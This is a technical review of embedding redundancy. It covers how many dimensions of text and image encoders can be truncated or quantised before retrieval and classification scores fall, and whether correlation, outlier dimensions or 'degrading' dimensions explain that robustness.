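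The method in *IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) gives every training image its own learned target vector and pushes all the targets apart, so it works even with a batch of one image. On medical images with batches of 1 to 64, it was more accurate than the contrastive and non-contrastive methods in the comparison, and its embeddings had higher rank and intrinsic dimension. The other methods tend to collapse in small batches, where rank should be most informative.

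### Rank and correlation side by side

None of these studies reports the mean absolute correlation alongside effective rank. One of the measures that Arputharaj and colleagues tested, Self-Cluster, comes close. It scales every embedding to length 1 and uses the mean squared cosine similarity $m$ over all pairs of inputs. For a large sample with $d$ dimensions,

$$\text{Self-Cluster} = \frac{d\,m - 1}{d - 1}$$

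Self-Cluster is 0 when the embeddings are spread evenly over the sphere and 1 when they are all identical. For centred embeddings whose dimensions have equal variances, equating the two earlier formulas for the participation ratio gives $d\,m = 1 + (d-1)\,\overline{\rho^2}$, so Self-Cluster equals $\overline{\rho^2}$, the mean squared correlation between dimensions.

The table gives Spearman correlations with probe accuracy for the 32 self-supervised encoders in the study. If the metrics predict accuracy well, the correlation should be strongly positive for RankMe and strongly negative for Self-Cluster.

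| Dataset | RankMe | RankMe per dimension | Self-Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 0.61 | −0.81 |
| ImageNet | 0.33 | 0.50 | −0.73 |
| Food-101 | 0.15 | 0.28 | −0.91 |
| Flowers-102 | −0.18 | 0.02 | −0.89 |
| Places-365 | 0.41 | 0.56 | −0.63 |
| EuroSAT | 0.62 | 0.00 | −0.25 |

Self-Cluster predicted accuracy better than RankMe on every dataset except EuroSAT, possibly because its squaring gives the strongest directions more weight, whereas RankMe's use of singular values gives weak directions more influence. But this is mixed evidence for correlation as a predictor. Real embeddings are rarely centred, so Self-Cluster also rises when all embeddings share a large common component, which correlations ignore. Self-Cluster also had no significant link to accuracy among the 209 supervised models.

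Klüttermann and colleagues found in their re-identification experiment that mean absolute correlation tracked accuracy more closely than plain rank did, though network size changed along with both measures.

All of these tests used images, and Arputharaj and colleagues leave other kinds of data to future work, so the results may not carry over to text encoders. Unlike a linear probe, cosine ranking can't reduce the weight of a useless direction, so extra rank like the rank InfoNCE added in Thayani's experiment could do more harm in a search engine than in a classifier.

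## How much of an embedding can be removed before performance falls?

Most text encoders keep more than 90% of their classification and retrieval scores after losing half of their dimensions. Retrieval scores usually fall first, and classification scores often hold up under much deeper cuts. How much can be removed also depends on the encoder's original number of dimensions, so percentages alone can mislead.

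### Six text encoders with half their dimensions

In 2025, Takeshita and colleagues truncated the embeddings of six contrastively trained text encoders. The encoders ranged in size from Paraphrase-MiniLM, with 17 million weights and 384 dimensions, to E5-Mistral, with 7 billion weights and 4,096 dimensions. They scored the encoders on 14 retrieval datasets from BEIR and 12 classification datasets from MTEB, a large collection of tests for text embeddings. For E5-Mistral, they used a small subset of BEIR called NanoBEIR because the model takes a lot of compute to run.

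Removing the last K% of the dimensions and removing a random K% produced very similar curves, and ten different random choices gave nearly the same scores. Random truncation was also compared with principal component analysis (PCA), which rotates the embeddings to their principal directions and keeps the strongest ones. The table gives relative performance after each method has halved the number of dimensions.

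| Encoder | Dimensions | Retrieval, random half | Retrieval, PCA | Classification, random half | Classification, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 768 | 97.7% | 99.4% | 96.6% | 99.6% |
| Contriever | 768 | 87.3% | 77.3% | 95.4% | 98.5% |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 95.9% | 90.6% | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 99.6% | 100.6% | 98.2% | 100.4% |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 94.6% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
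| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 95.9% | 100.2% | 97.8% | 99.9% |

After random truncation, the six encoders kept an average of 95.2% of their retrieval scores and 97.2% of their classification scores. Contriever lost 12.7% on retrieval, although Takeshita and colleagues summarise the loss as less than 10%.

PCA did better than random truncation on classification with every encoder, and on retrieval with four of the six. It did much worse on retrieval with the other two, Contriever and E5-large. PCA was fitted to 20,000 sentences from a dataset of short sentence pairs, and the directions along which their embeddings vary most may not be the ones that separate BEIR's documents.

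For five of the six encoders, relative performance fell below 80% only once 80% of the dimensions were removed. E5-Mistral kept 90% of its performance after losing 90% of its dimensions, but the 410 that remained are still more than Paraphrase-MiniLM has in total.

Removing the last half of the dimensions also changed the order of the retrieved documents only moderately. The rank correlation between the old and new orderings stayed above 0.8 for every encoder. But this correlation covers all documents, so it could stay high even if an encoder reordered the top ten results, which are the only ones that count toward nDCG@10.

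Relative performance can also make classification look more robust than it is. Guessing between two equally common classes gives 50% accuracy. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 85.5%, its relative performance is 95%, but it has lost 11% of its advantage over guessing. Retrieval scores barely have this problem, because a random ranking of thousands of documents scores close to zero.

### Some tasks need more dimensions than others

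Some recent encoders take an instruction along with the text, such as a request to identify the topic of a Reddit post from its title. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) tests several of these, along with smaller encoders, on four kinds of task using only the first dimensions of each embedding. Clustering scores measure how well groups of nearby embeddings match the true categories, and sentence similarity scores compare cosine similarities with human ratings.

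The table gives the scores of gte-Qwen2, an encoder built on a language model with 7.6 billion weights. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dimensions kept | Share of the total | Classification | Clustering | Sentence similarity | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 100% | 87.2 | 68.4 | 84.8 | 69.2 |
| 1,024 | 29% | 87.3 | 68.2 | 84.2 | 68.3 |
| 512 | 14% | 87.1 | 68.1 | 83.4 | 67.6 |
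| 128 | 3.6% | 86.9 | 67.5 | 81.5 | 62.2 |
| 32 | 0.9% | 87.2 | 66.1 | 78.2 | 41.4 |
| 8 | 0.2% | 85.7 | 56.1 | 66.5 | 4.8 |

At 128 dimensions, gte-Qwen2 kept 90% of its retrieval score, 96% of its sentence similarity score and 99% of its clustering score. At eight dimensions, it could still classify texts but could hardly retrieve documents. Choosing the dimensions at random gave similar results, including a retrieval score of 61.8 with 128 dimensions.

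Part of the reason is that retrieval needs more information from an embedding than these classification tasks do. Four of the five classification datasets have only two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and the fifth has five ratings. Retrieval requires distinguishing a relevant document from many similar ones, and cosine ranking can't reweight the remaining dimensions as a classifier can.

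With only two dimensions, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3, which is 88% of its full score. Always guessing the most common class would score at least 44% on average over these five datasets, so the two-dimensional version kept at most 75% of the full model's advantage over guessing.

The encoder also produces a different embedding for each instruction, so the table's columns describe different vectors, and the instructions may account for some of the difference between tasks. But four of the six encoders that Takeshita and colleagues tested use no prompts, and three of those four also lost more on retrieval than on classification.

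Smaller encoders lost more performance when their embeddings were truncated. At 128 dimensions, E5-large's clustering score fell by about 13 points, while that of gte-Qwen2, a larger encoder, fell by 0.9, even though E5-large had kept 12.5% of its dimensions and gte-Qwen2 only 3.6%.

### Cutting the hidden state of a language model

A language model that generates text also computes a final vector, its last hidden state, and uses it to predict the next word. Takeshita and colleagues removed half of this vector's dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, along with the matching weights in the layer that makes the prediction.

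On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama's accuracy fell from 68% to between 58% and 59%, depending on which half was removed, and Qwen's fell from 72% to 71%. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 76% to 1% and Qwen's from 77% to at most 5%. Choosing a multiple-choice answer takes one prediction, whereas a worked solution takes dozens or hundreds, and an early mistake can make the later steps wrong.

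Relative performance on SQuAD v2, a reading comprehension test, was also high, at 96.5% for Llama and 99.9% for Qwen, but this is not evidence that the models could still comprehend text. Both models scored exactly 50.07 whichever half they lost, and a model can get that score by never answering, because 50.07% of the test's questions have no answer.

### Training the first dimensions to work alone

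The usual way to prepare an encoder for truncation is Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls. Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, proposed adding up the training loss over several prefixes of the embedding, where a prefix is its first $m$ dimensions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} c_m\,\ell(u_{1:m})$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of sizes chosen before training, $u_{1:m}$ is the first $m$ dimensions of the embedding $u$, $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, and $c_m$ is a weight, usually 1. For a contrastive encoder, $\ell$ can be InfoNCE, with each prefix separately scaled to length 1.

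Suppose the sizes are 64, 128, 256, 512 and 768. The first 64 dimensions affect all five losses, while the last 256 affect only one. Training therefore puts the most widely useful information at the front. A user can keep the first 128 dimensions and discard the rest without running the encoder again.

Kusupati and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's labels with nine prefix sizes, from 8 to 2,048 dimensions. At every size, the prefix was at least as accurate as a separate network trained with only that many dimensions. Random subsets of an ordinary network's dimensions lost far more accuracy as the size shrank. This method, called Matryoshka training, has since become common in text encoders, including Qwen3-Embedding and EmbeddingGemma.

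*To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) examined whether text encoders need Matryoshka representation learning (MRL). It first compared eight published encoders, four trained with MRL and four without, by removing the last part of each embedding. Among the four larger encoders, with about 4 billion weights each, it found no difference in robustness at any level of truncation. Among the smaller ones, two MRL encoders held up better than the others in some tests, EmbeddingGemma on classification and the small Qwen3-Embedding on retrieval once more than 80% of the dimensions were gone.

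Published encoders differ in much more than whether they were trained with the Matryoshka loss, so Takeshita and colleagues also trained ten encoders themselves. They started from five pretrained models (two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, plus T5) and trained each one with and without that loss, using the same data. The encoders trained without it scored higher in almost every comparison until about 80% of the dimensions were removed. Beyond that point, the Matryoshka encoders scored higher, and their lead grew with further truncation.

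For a 768-dimensional encoder, an 80% cut leaves about 154 dimensions. Matryoshka training helps if the embedding is cut to 64 dimensions, but if it is only halved, the training doesn't help and may slightly reduce performance. This is compatible with the 2022 results, where the largest advantages were at sizes such as 8 or 16 out of 2,048. The ten encoders were small and trained on a fairly small dataset of sentence pairs, so the point at which Matryoshka training starts to help may differ for better-trained encoders.

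Matryoshka training doesn't remove the difference between tasks either. In *Spread-Out Regularization in Matryoshka Text Embeddings*, Zhou and Bach trained a 768-dimensional encoder with the five sizes in the example above. The table gives its relative performance at the three smallest sizes.

| Dimensions kept | Sentence similarity | Clustering | Classification | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
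| 256 | 98% | 98% | 96% | 80% |
| 128 | 96% | 95% | 92% | 52% |
| 64 | 95% | 91% | 84% | 32% |

Retrieval again lost by far the most performance. But classification lost more than sentence similarity, the reverse of the order for gte-Qwen2, so the order of the other tasks depends on the encoder and the datasets. This encoder was also a weak retriever, scoring only 31.6 out of 100 with all its dimensions. A stronger one might tolerate losing more of them.

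### Fewer dimensions or fewer bits?

Besides truncation, quantisation can also save storage by rounding each dimension, normally a 32-bit number, to a format with fewer bits. One-bit quantisation keeps only the sign of each number. An embedding with $d$ dimensions and $b$ bits per dimension takes $d \times b$ bits. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2026) combined truncation and quantisation for five encoders.

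Combining truncation with quantization preserves much more of the retrieval score than truncation alone. Keeping 32 dimensions of gte-Qwen2 at full precision takes 1,024 bits, or 0.9% of the original storage, and kept 60% of the retrieval score in the experiment described earlier. Keeping 512 dimensions with two bits each takes the same storage but kept 96% of the score on the same six datasets.

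The table gives the percentage of the original score that each encoder kept within a storage limit, using the first dimensions of the embedding.

| Encoder | Storage limit | Classification | Clustering | Sentence similarity | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2 (3,584 dimensions) | 1% | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 96.0 |
| | 0.1% | 97.8 | 92.9 | 87.1 | 48.0 |
| E5-large (1,024 dimensions) | 10% | 99.4 | 97.2 | 100.4 | 95.9 |
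| | 1% | 91.0 | 70.8 | 96.6 | 58.2 |
| Nomic Embed (768 dimensions) | 10% | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 98.9 |
| | 1% | 86.4 | 82.2 | 93.9 | 66.0 |

Kisako and colleagues used the test scores to choose the best combination of dimensions and bits within each size limit, so their figures are slightly optimistic. At 1% of its original size, gte-Qwen2 kept far more of its performance than Nomic Embed, even though only Nomic Embed had Matryoshka training. One reason is that gte-Qwen2's embeddings have 3,584 dimensions and Nomic Embed's have 768, so 1% of a gte-Qwen2 embedding is nearly five times as many bits.

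When storage is less tight, lowering precision preserves retrieval performance better than removing dimensions. Within the 10% storage limit, the best setting for gte-Qwen2 and E5-large kept every dimension at two bits. With that setting, gte-Qwen2 kept 99.2% of its retrieval score at about 6% of its original storage. Truncating it to 384 dimensions without lowering precision kept 96.5% at about 11%.

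Classification can work with very little of an embedding. When Kisako and colleagues reduced gte-Qwen2's embeddings with PCA and then applied a random rotation to even out the variances, two dimensions of four bits each, or one byte per text, kept 99.5% of the classification score. One byte can take only 256 values, which is plenty for sorting reviews into two classes. In retrieval, many documents would have to share each value, and the best one-byte setting kept 5.9% of the score.

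### Random subsets of an image network's dimensions

Image networks had shown the same robustness earlier. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) found that a linear probe on a random 20% of ResNet-50's last-layer dimensions came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. They call this diffused redundancy because almost any sufficiently large random subset of the layer performs nearly as well as the whole.

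They measure it as the share of dimensions that one can discard at random while keeping, on average, at least a fraction $\delta$ of the full performance:

$$\text{DR}(\delta) = 1 - \frac{1}{d}\,\min\Big\{k : \operatorname*{mean}_{|m| = k}\ \frac{T(m)}{T(\text{all})} \ge \delta\Big\}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $m$ is a random subset of $k$ of them, and $T$ is the accuracy of a new linear probe trained on that subset. There are too many subsets to test them all, so Nanda and colleagues tried five random subsets for each of a few values of $k$, which makes the results approximate. The table gives the share of dimensions that can be removed at $\delta = 0.9$ for networks trained on ImageNet.

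| Network | Dimensions | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

The number of dimensions needed also depends on the task. CIFAR-100 and Flowers, with 100 and 102 classes, need more than CIFAR-10 and Pets, with 10 and 37. Flowers needs 80% of ResNet-50's dimensions, so removing half of an embedding isn't safe for every task.

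On CIFAR-10, wider networks can discard a larger share of their dimensions, but the number they need is similar, at about 115 for ViT-S/16, 102 for ResNet-18, and 205 for both ResNet-50 and VGG-16. This redundancy fades in narrow layers. When Nanda and colleagues tested versions of ResNet-50 with smaller last layers, the one with eight dimensions needed all eight.

They compared 30 networks. Those trained on the larger ImageNet-21k had more diffused redundancy than those trained on the standard ImageNet. So did networks with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. A ResNet-50 with Matryoshka training also worked well with random subsets of its dimensions. Taking its first dimensions in order was better only for very small subsets, much as in the later text experiments.

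These networks all learned from class labels, without contrastive training. The results show that tolerance to truncation isn't specific to contrastive encoders, but don't show how much truncation encoders trained with SimCLR or similar methods can tolerate.

### Which classes and queries lose most?

Average accuracy does not show how evenly a loss is spread across classes. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on each of ten equally common classes, and truncation lowers its average accuracy to 85.5%. Relative performance is 95% whether every class fell to 85.5% or nine classes stayed at 90% and the tenth fell to 45%.

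Nanda and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is the average difference in accuracy over all pairs of classes, including each class paired with itself, divided by twice the mean accuracy. It is 0 when all classes have the same accuracy and 0.047 in the example with one failing class.

In all the networks and datasets they compared, the Gini coefficient rose as they removed dimensions and accuracy fell. Part of this rise is arithmetic, since the same gap between class accuracies gives a higher coefficient when the mean is lower. But their plots of each class's accuracy show that the classes were almost equal with the full layer, and that truncation hurt a few of them much more than the rest. With very few dimensions, the probe assigned most images to a handful of classes.

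The network with Matryoshka training had slightly more unequal accuracy across classes than the others at some levels of overall accuracy. Nanda and colleagues warn that truncating embeddings to save computation could therefore be unfair if the classes correspond to groups of people, though they tested only pictures of objects, animals and flowers.

The text experiments report averages over whole datasets, not accuracies for each class. But for retrieval, Zhou and Bach split their Matryoshka encoder's scores by query length in tokens (words or pieces of words).

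| Length of query | Score with 768 dimensions | Score with 64 dimensions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 tokens | 31.0 | 9.1 | 29% |
| 100 to 300 tokens | 66.8 | 49.6 | 74% |
| Over 300 tokens | 63.5 | 50.6 | 80% |

Short queries scored lowest before truncation and lost the largest share of their score. Length may not be the cause, because queries of different lengths probably come from different datasets, and some datasets are harder than others. But people usually type only a few words into a search engine, so if the pattern holds for other encoders, heavy truncation would harm ordinary searches most.

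## Does correlation explain why removing dimensions costs so little?

Correlation only partly explains why removing dimensions does so little damage, and nobody has measured how large that part is. Correlated dimensions make an embedding more tolerant of truncation, but an encoder with no correlation at all could also lose half its dimensions with little harm. Takeshita and colleagues tested the idea directly in 2025 and found no clear link, but the correlations in their encoders varied so little that the experiment was very unlikely to find one.

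### Copies as insurance

Suppose 1,024 dimensions hold 256 independent signals, each copied into four dimensions. If someone deletes half the dimensions at random, a signal vanishes only when all four of its copies go. The chance of that is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 6\%$$

so about 16 of the 256 signals vanish. A linear probe could recover the other 240 completely. Cosine ranking does a little worse, because a signal with four surviving copies counts four times as much as a signal with one.

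The mean absolute correlation is 0.003, close to zero as it was for the doubled dimensions earlier, so a low average doesn't rule out this kind of redundancy.

### A large lead needs no copies

A search engine ranks the right document above a wrong one when the right one is more similar to the query. Cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions, so the right document's lead is also a sum, with one contribution from each dimension. Suppose these contributions are independent, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Over $d$ dimensions the lead averages $d\mu$ and has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{d}$. Measured in standard deviations, the lead is

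$$\frac{d\mu}{s\sqrt d} = \sqrt d\,\frac{\mu}{s}$$

No dimension in this example repeats any other, and removing half of them divides the lead, measured in standard deviations, by $\sqrt 2$. A lead of 5 standard deviations becomes 3.5, and the chance that the wrong document scores higher rises from about 3 in 10 million to about 2 in 10,000.

With 1,024 dimensions, a lead of 5 standard deviations means that a single dimension scores the right document higher only 56% of the time. The full embedding is accurate because it adds up many weak signals, and adding up 512 of them still nearly always gives the right answer.

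An error rate of 2 in 10,000 is negligible for a classifier with ten classes, but in a search through 10,000 documents, about two wrong documents would rank above the right one on average. This may be one reason retrieval scores usually fall before classification scores.

Correlation helps when many documents compete or the lead is small. Suppose the embeddings use $k$ directions evenly, every direction contributes at random to all $d$ dimensions, and $m$ randomly chosen dimensions remain. The remaining dimensions then give an estimate of the full similarity, and the error in that estimate reduces the lead, in standard deviations, to the fraction

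$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + k\left(\frac{1}{m}-\frac{1}{d}\right)}}$$

For half of $d$ independent dimensions, $k = d$ and the fraction is 0.71, as before. With four copies of each signal, it is 0.89. For the T5 encoders of Takeshita and colleagues, which have an estimated 71 effective directions in 768 dimensions, the fraction would be 0.96. The table shows how many times per million comparisons the wrong document would score higher than the right one.

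| Lead at full size | All dimensions | Half, independent | Half, four copies of each signal | Half, 71 directions in 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations | 0.3 | 200 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1,350 | 16,900 | 3,600 | 2,100 |
| 2 standard deviations | 22,800 | 78,600 | 36,800 | 27,800 |

### The T5 and BERT checkpoints

Testing the correlation hypothesis requires encoders that differ in correlation and little else. To get them, Takeshita and colleagues trained T5 and BERT with InfoNCE on sentence pairs until the validation loss stopped improving, and saved checkpoints, or copies of each network, at successive points in training. For each checkpoint, they measured the mean absolute correlation, the retrieval score on the 13 datasets of NanoBEIR, and the share of that score that remained after they removed the last half of the dimensions.

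Correlation between dimensions was expected to fall during training. If correlation is what limits the loss from truncation, later checkpoints should score higher at full size but lose a larger share of their score when half the dimensions are removed.

They also tested anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to crowd into a narrow part of the space, using the uniformity loss and IsoScore. Crowded embeddings have a high uniformity loss and a low IsoScore. The ranges below are approximate readings from their plots, and the last three rows give Pearson correlations across checkpoints.

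| | T5 | BERT | Sign if redundancy protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retrieval score during training | 0.22 to 0.26 | 0.31 to 0.345 | |
| Mean absolute correlation, start to end | 0.095 to 0.090 | 0.071 to 0.069 | |
| Relative performance at half size | 98% to 102% | 94.5% to 98% | |
| Relative performance and mean absolute correlation | 0.45 | −0.30 | Positive |
| Relative performance and uniformity loss | 0.36 | −0.35 | Positive |
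| Relative performance and IsoScore | −0.47 | 0.39 | Negative |

Training lowered the correlation between dimensions and improved retrieval, as expected, but the relative performance of the halved embeddings showed no trend. Takeshita and colleagues concluded that neither correlation nor anisotropy explains why truncated embeddings work so well.

### What the experiment could have detected

The T5 checkpoints cover a very narrow range of correlation. A fall in correlation from 0.095 to 0.090 raises the number of effective directions from about 65 to about 71, by the earlier formula for the participation ratio. The halved embedding would then keep 95.7% of its lead instead of 96.0%, so relative performance would barely have changed even if redundancy were the whole explanation.

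An encoder with a mean absolute correlation of 0.02 would have about 520 effective directions and keep 77% of its lead. A range from 0.02 to 0.09 would therefore be a real test. Ordinary contrastive training of T5 or BERT doesn't produce that range, but adding a decorrelation term to the loss might.

The retrieval scores are also too noisy to show a small effect. NanoBEIR has about 50 queries per dataset, or 650 in total. If a query's only relevant document drops from rank 1 to rank 2, its nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.63, and the average over all queries falls by about 0.0006. At a T5 score of 0.25, four such drops change relative performance by about one percentage point.

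A correlation of 0.45 may still reflect a real relationship. All three T5 correlations have the sign the hypothesis predicts, but all three BERT correlations have the opposite sign. If T5 had 15 independent checkpoints, the 95% confidence interval around 0.45 would run from about −0.1 to 0.8. Checkpoints from one training run resemble their neighbours, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The difference between the two models does fit the hypothesis. T5's dimensions are more correlated than BERT's, and T5 kept more of its score when half of its dimensions were removed. But these are only two models, and they differ in many other ways.

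Both encoders were also weak retrievers. The published Sentence-T5 scores about 0.49 on the same benchmark, nearly twice the score of the T5 trained for this experiment. Takeshita and colleagues confirmed that three T5 runs with different random seeds had almost identical truncation curves, but they compared checkpoints only after removing the last half of the dimensions. Removing more would have been more informative, because the formula predicts larger differences between encoders when few dimensions remain.

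### Instructions that change the embedding

*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* offers contrary evidence. It embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts with encoders that take an instruction, using different instructions for each kind of task, and measured the IsoScore each time. For gte-Qwen2, the average was 0.005 with classification instructions and 0.078 with retrieval-query instructions, which correspond to about 20 and 280 effective directions out of 3,584 dimensions.

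With 128 dimensions left, the formula gives 93% of the lead for 20 directions and 57% for 280. At that size, gte-Qwen2 kept 99% of its classification score and 90% of its retrieval score, so the measured losses have the same order. The intrinsic dimension of the embeddings also stayed nearly constant until only about 128 dimensions remained, which suggests the first few hundred dimensions hold most of the structure.

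But both the task and the redundancy differ in this comparison, and retrieval would probably need more dimensions than classification even if the embeddings were identical. Truncating the retrieval embeddings and using them for classification would separate the two effects.

Comparing encoders on a single task avoids that problem. E5-large has an IsoScore of 0.20, or about 200 effective directions, while gte-Qwen2 has about 22 when given its clustering instructions. When cut to 128 dimensions, E5-large lost about 13 points on clustering and gte-Qwen2 lost less than one. The hypothesis predicts this difference, but gte-Qwen2 is also a far larger model built on a different network.

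### Outlier dimensions

Another possible explanation is that a few dimensions account for nearly all of an encoder's performance, so removing the others hardly matters. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) gave a reason to suspect this by showing that one to five "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between word vectors in language models such as BERT and GPT-2. In the second-to-last layer of BERT, removing one dimension left similarities that explained only 5% of the variance in the original ones.

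Those were language models without contrastive training. To look for similar dimensions in text encoders, Takeshita and colleagues averaged each encoder's embeddings of all NanoBEIR queries and marked the dimensions whose average lay more than three standard deviations from the rest. They removed these outliers and, for comparison, the same number of randomly chosen ordinary dimensions, using ten random selections.

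| Encoder | Outliers | Score without outliers | Score without as many ordinary dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 5 | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| Contriever | 3 | 0.525 | 0.524 |
| E5-large | 1 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| E5-Mistral | 32 | 0.651 | 0.626 |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 2 | 0.483 | 0.483 |
| Sentence-T5 | 2 | 0.489 | 0.489 |

Removing the outliers made no difference for five of the six encoders. The sixth, E5-Mistral, scored 0.025 higher without them, about 40 times the standard deviation of the ten comparison runs, so its outliers do harm retrieval.

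Scores hardly varied between random truncations, which is also evidence against this explanation. If one or two dimensions determined the ranking, each would be deleted in about half of the random truncations, and scores would vary widely.

### Random subsets of an image network

Nanda and colleagues also studied why random subsets of an image network's dimensions work so well. They compared linear probes on a random subset of $k$ dimensions with probes on the $k$ strongest principal components, which capture as much variance as any $k$ directions can. The probes on the random subset were less accurate when it contained less than about 20% of the layer's dimensions. Above that, their accuracy closely followed that of the probes on the principal components.

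This match alone doesn't show redundancy, because if the embeddings spread equally in all directions, any $k$ dimensions would be as good as any $k$ principal components. But the $k$ weakest components did much worse than a random subset, so the useful variation must lie in a limited number of directions that most large subsets can capture. In that sense, redundancy helps explain why these networks tolerate losing dimensions.

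The formula also fits the earlier finding that tolerance fades in narrow layers, which have few dimensions to spare for each direction they use.

Nanda and colleagues also multiplied the layer by a random matrix to produce $k$ new dimensions, each a mixture of all the old ones. Probes on these random projections did significantly worse than probes on random subsets of the original dimensions. If every direction contributed at random to all dimensions, as the formula assumes, both should do equally well. So the network's own dimensions seem to hold information in a more usable form than random mixtures do.

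The probe's training settings could have caused part of that gap. However, *Knowledge Base Index Compression via Dimensionality and Precision Reduction* (2022) reports the same ordering in document retrieval, which needs no probe. Keeping random dimensions of a text encoder's embeddings worked better there than random projection.

A further experiment changed the correlation during training. Nanda and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with DeCov, which penalizes covariances between a layer's dimensions, and eight more with different strengths of dropout. They expected both methods to make the networks more tolerant of removing dimensions, because both discourage dimensions from depending on one another, which should make small groups of dimensions useful on their own. The hypothesis that Takeshita and colleagues tested predicts the opposite for DeCov, because removing correlation should remove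 the redundancy that compensates for lost dimensions.

Tolerance was almost the same with DeCov and at every strength of dropout. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tolerance may be unavoidable once a layer is wide enough. The result is less decisive than it sounds, because they don't report how far DeCov lowered the correlations, and they tested it at only one weight. Dropout also isn't a reliable way to reduce correlation, because a network that must cope with missing units could learn to keep spare copies, which would increase correlation.

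The dimensions of a supervised text model can be highly redundant. In *Few Dimensions are Enough*, Fukuhata and Kano (2025) fine-tuned BERT on eight language tasks, then restricted the classifier to two of its 768 dimensions, chosen on validation data. On two-class sentiment classification, accuracy was 94.2% with the best pair and 94.8% with all dimensions. On a three-class task, it was 75.1% with the best pair and 83.2% with all dimensions. A two-class task needs only one direction, and fine-tuning can encode that direction in many dimensions at once. Training without dropout gave similar results, so dropout doesn't seem to cause the redundancy.

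### Do many dimensions lower the score?

After rejecting correlation, anisotropy and outliers as explanations, Takeshita and colleagues proposed another. They removed one dimension at a time from each encoder and recomputed the average score. If the score rose, they called the dimension degrading. The table gives the number of degrading dimensions.

| Encoder | Dimensions | Degrading, retrieval | Degrading, classification |
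|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 768 | 595 (77%) | 246 (32%) |
| Contriever | 768 | 498 (65%) | 398 (52%) |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 308 (30%) | 430 (42%) |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 2,652 (65%) | 1,932 (47%) |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 117 (30%) | 182 (47%) |
| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 204 (27%) | 277 (36%) |

Harmful dimensions are spread evenly throughout the embeddings, so removing dimensions at random takes out both harmful and helpful ones. Under this explanation, the two effects nearly cancel and the score hardly changes.

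Takeshita and colleagues found support for this when they removed only the degrading dimensions, in increasing numbers. Sentence-T5 then scored higher than it did with all its dimensions, and Contriever's scores fell more slowly than under ordinary truncation. Removing only the helpful dimensions made scores fall quickly.

If cancellation explained why encoders tolerate losing dimensions, those with a larger share of degrading dimensions should lose less performance when half their dimensions are removed. Across the six encoders, the correlation between the share of degrading dimensions and relative performance after random halving is about zero for retrieval and −0.2 for classification. Contriever has one of the highest shares for retrieval and by far the largest loss. These results don't support the cancellation explanation, but six encoders are too few to be conclusive, and five of the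 retrieval losses come from the full BEIR datasets rather than NanoBEIR.

The effects of removing dimensions one at a time also don't sum to the effect of removing them together. Removing any single dimension from MPNet usually raised its score of 0.576, but removing all 768 would reduce it to zero. A dimension's contribution while the other 767 remain is a poor guide to its contribution once half of them are gone.

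### Could the degrading dimensions be noise?

The single-dimension effects are tiny. The plotted changes in retrieval score span only about 0.003 to 0.006 for each encoder, and the changes in classification score span between 0.0006 and 0.003. Suppose that removing one dimension alters the nDCG@10 of ten of the 650 queries by 0.37 each, upwards or downwards at random. The average score would typically move by

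$$\frac{0.37 \times \sqrt{10}}{650} \approx 0.002$$

which is about the size of the plotted changes. Takeshita and colleagues counted any rise as degrading, without testing whether it was larger than chance would produce.

Many useful dimensions would count as degrading by chance alone. Removing one dimension can reorder only documents that were nearly tied. In a near tie, the dimensions' contributions to the difference between the two scores add up to almost zero, so those favouring the wrong document balance those favouring the right one. Roughly half the dimensions will therefore look harmful for that query, even if every dimension is equally useful over all possible queries.

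This could also explain why the shares differ so much from 50%, as with MPNet's 77% for retrieval and 32% for classification. Removing any dimension affects the same near ties. If the full embedding happened to get most of these wrong, almost any removal would raise the score, and if it happened to get most right, almost any removal would lower it.

Takeshita and colleagues checked whether the same dimensions were degrading in several datasets. None was degrading in all 13, but more than 20% of MPNet's dimensions were degrading in five. If each dimension independently had a 40% chance of looking degrading in each dataset, 22% would do so in exactly five, so this overlap is not evidence that particular dimensions are defective across datasets.

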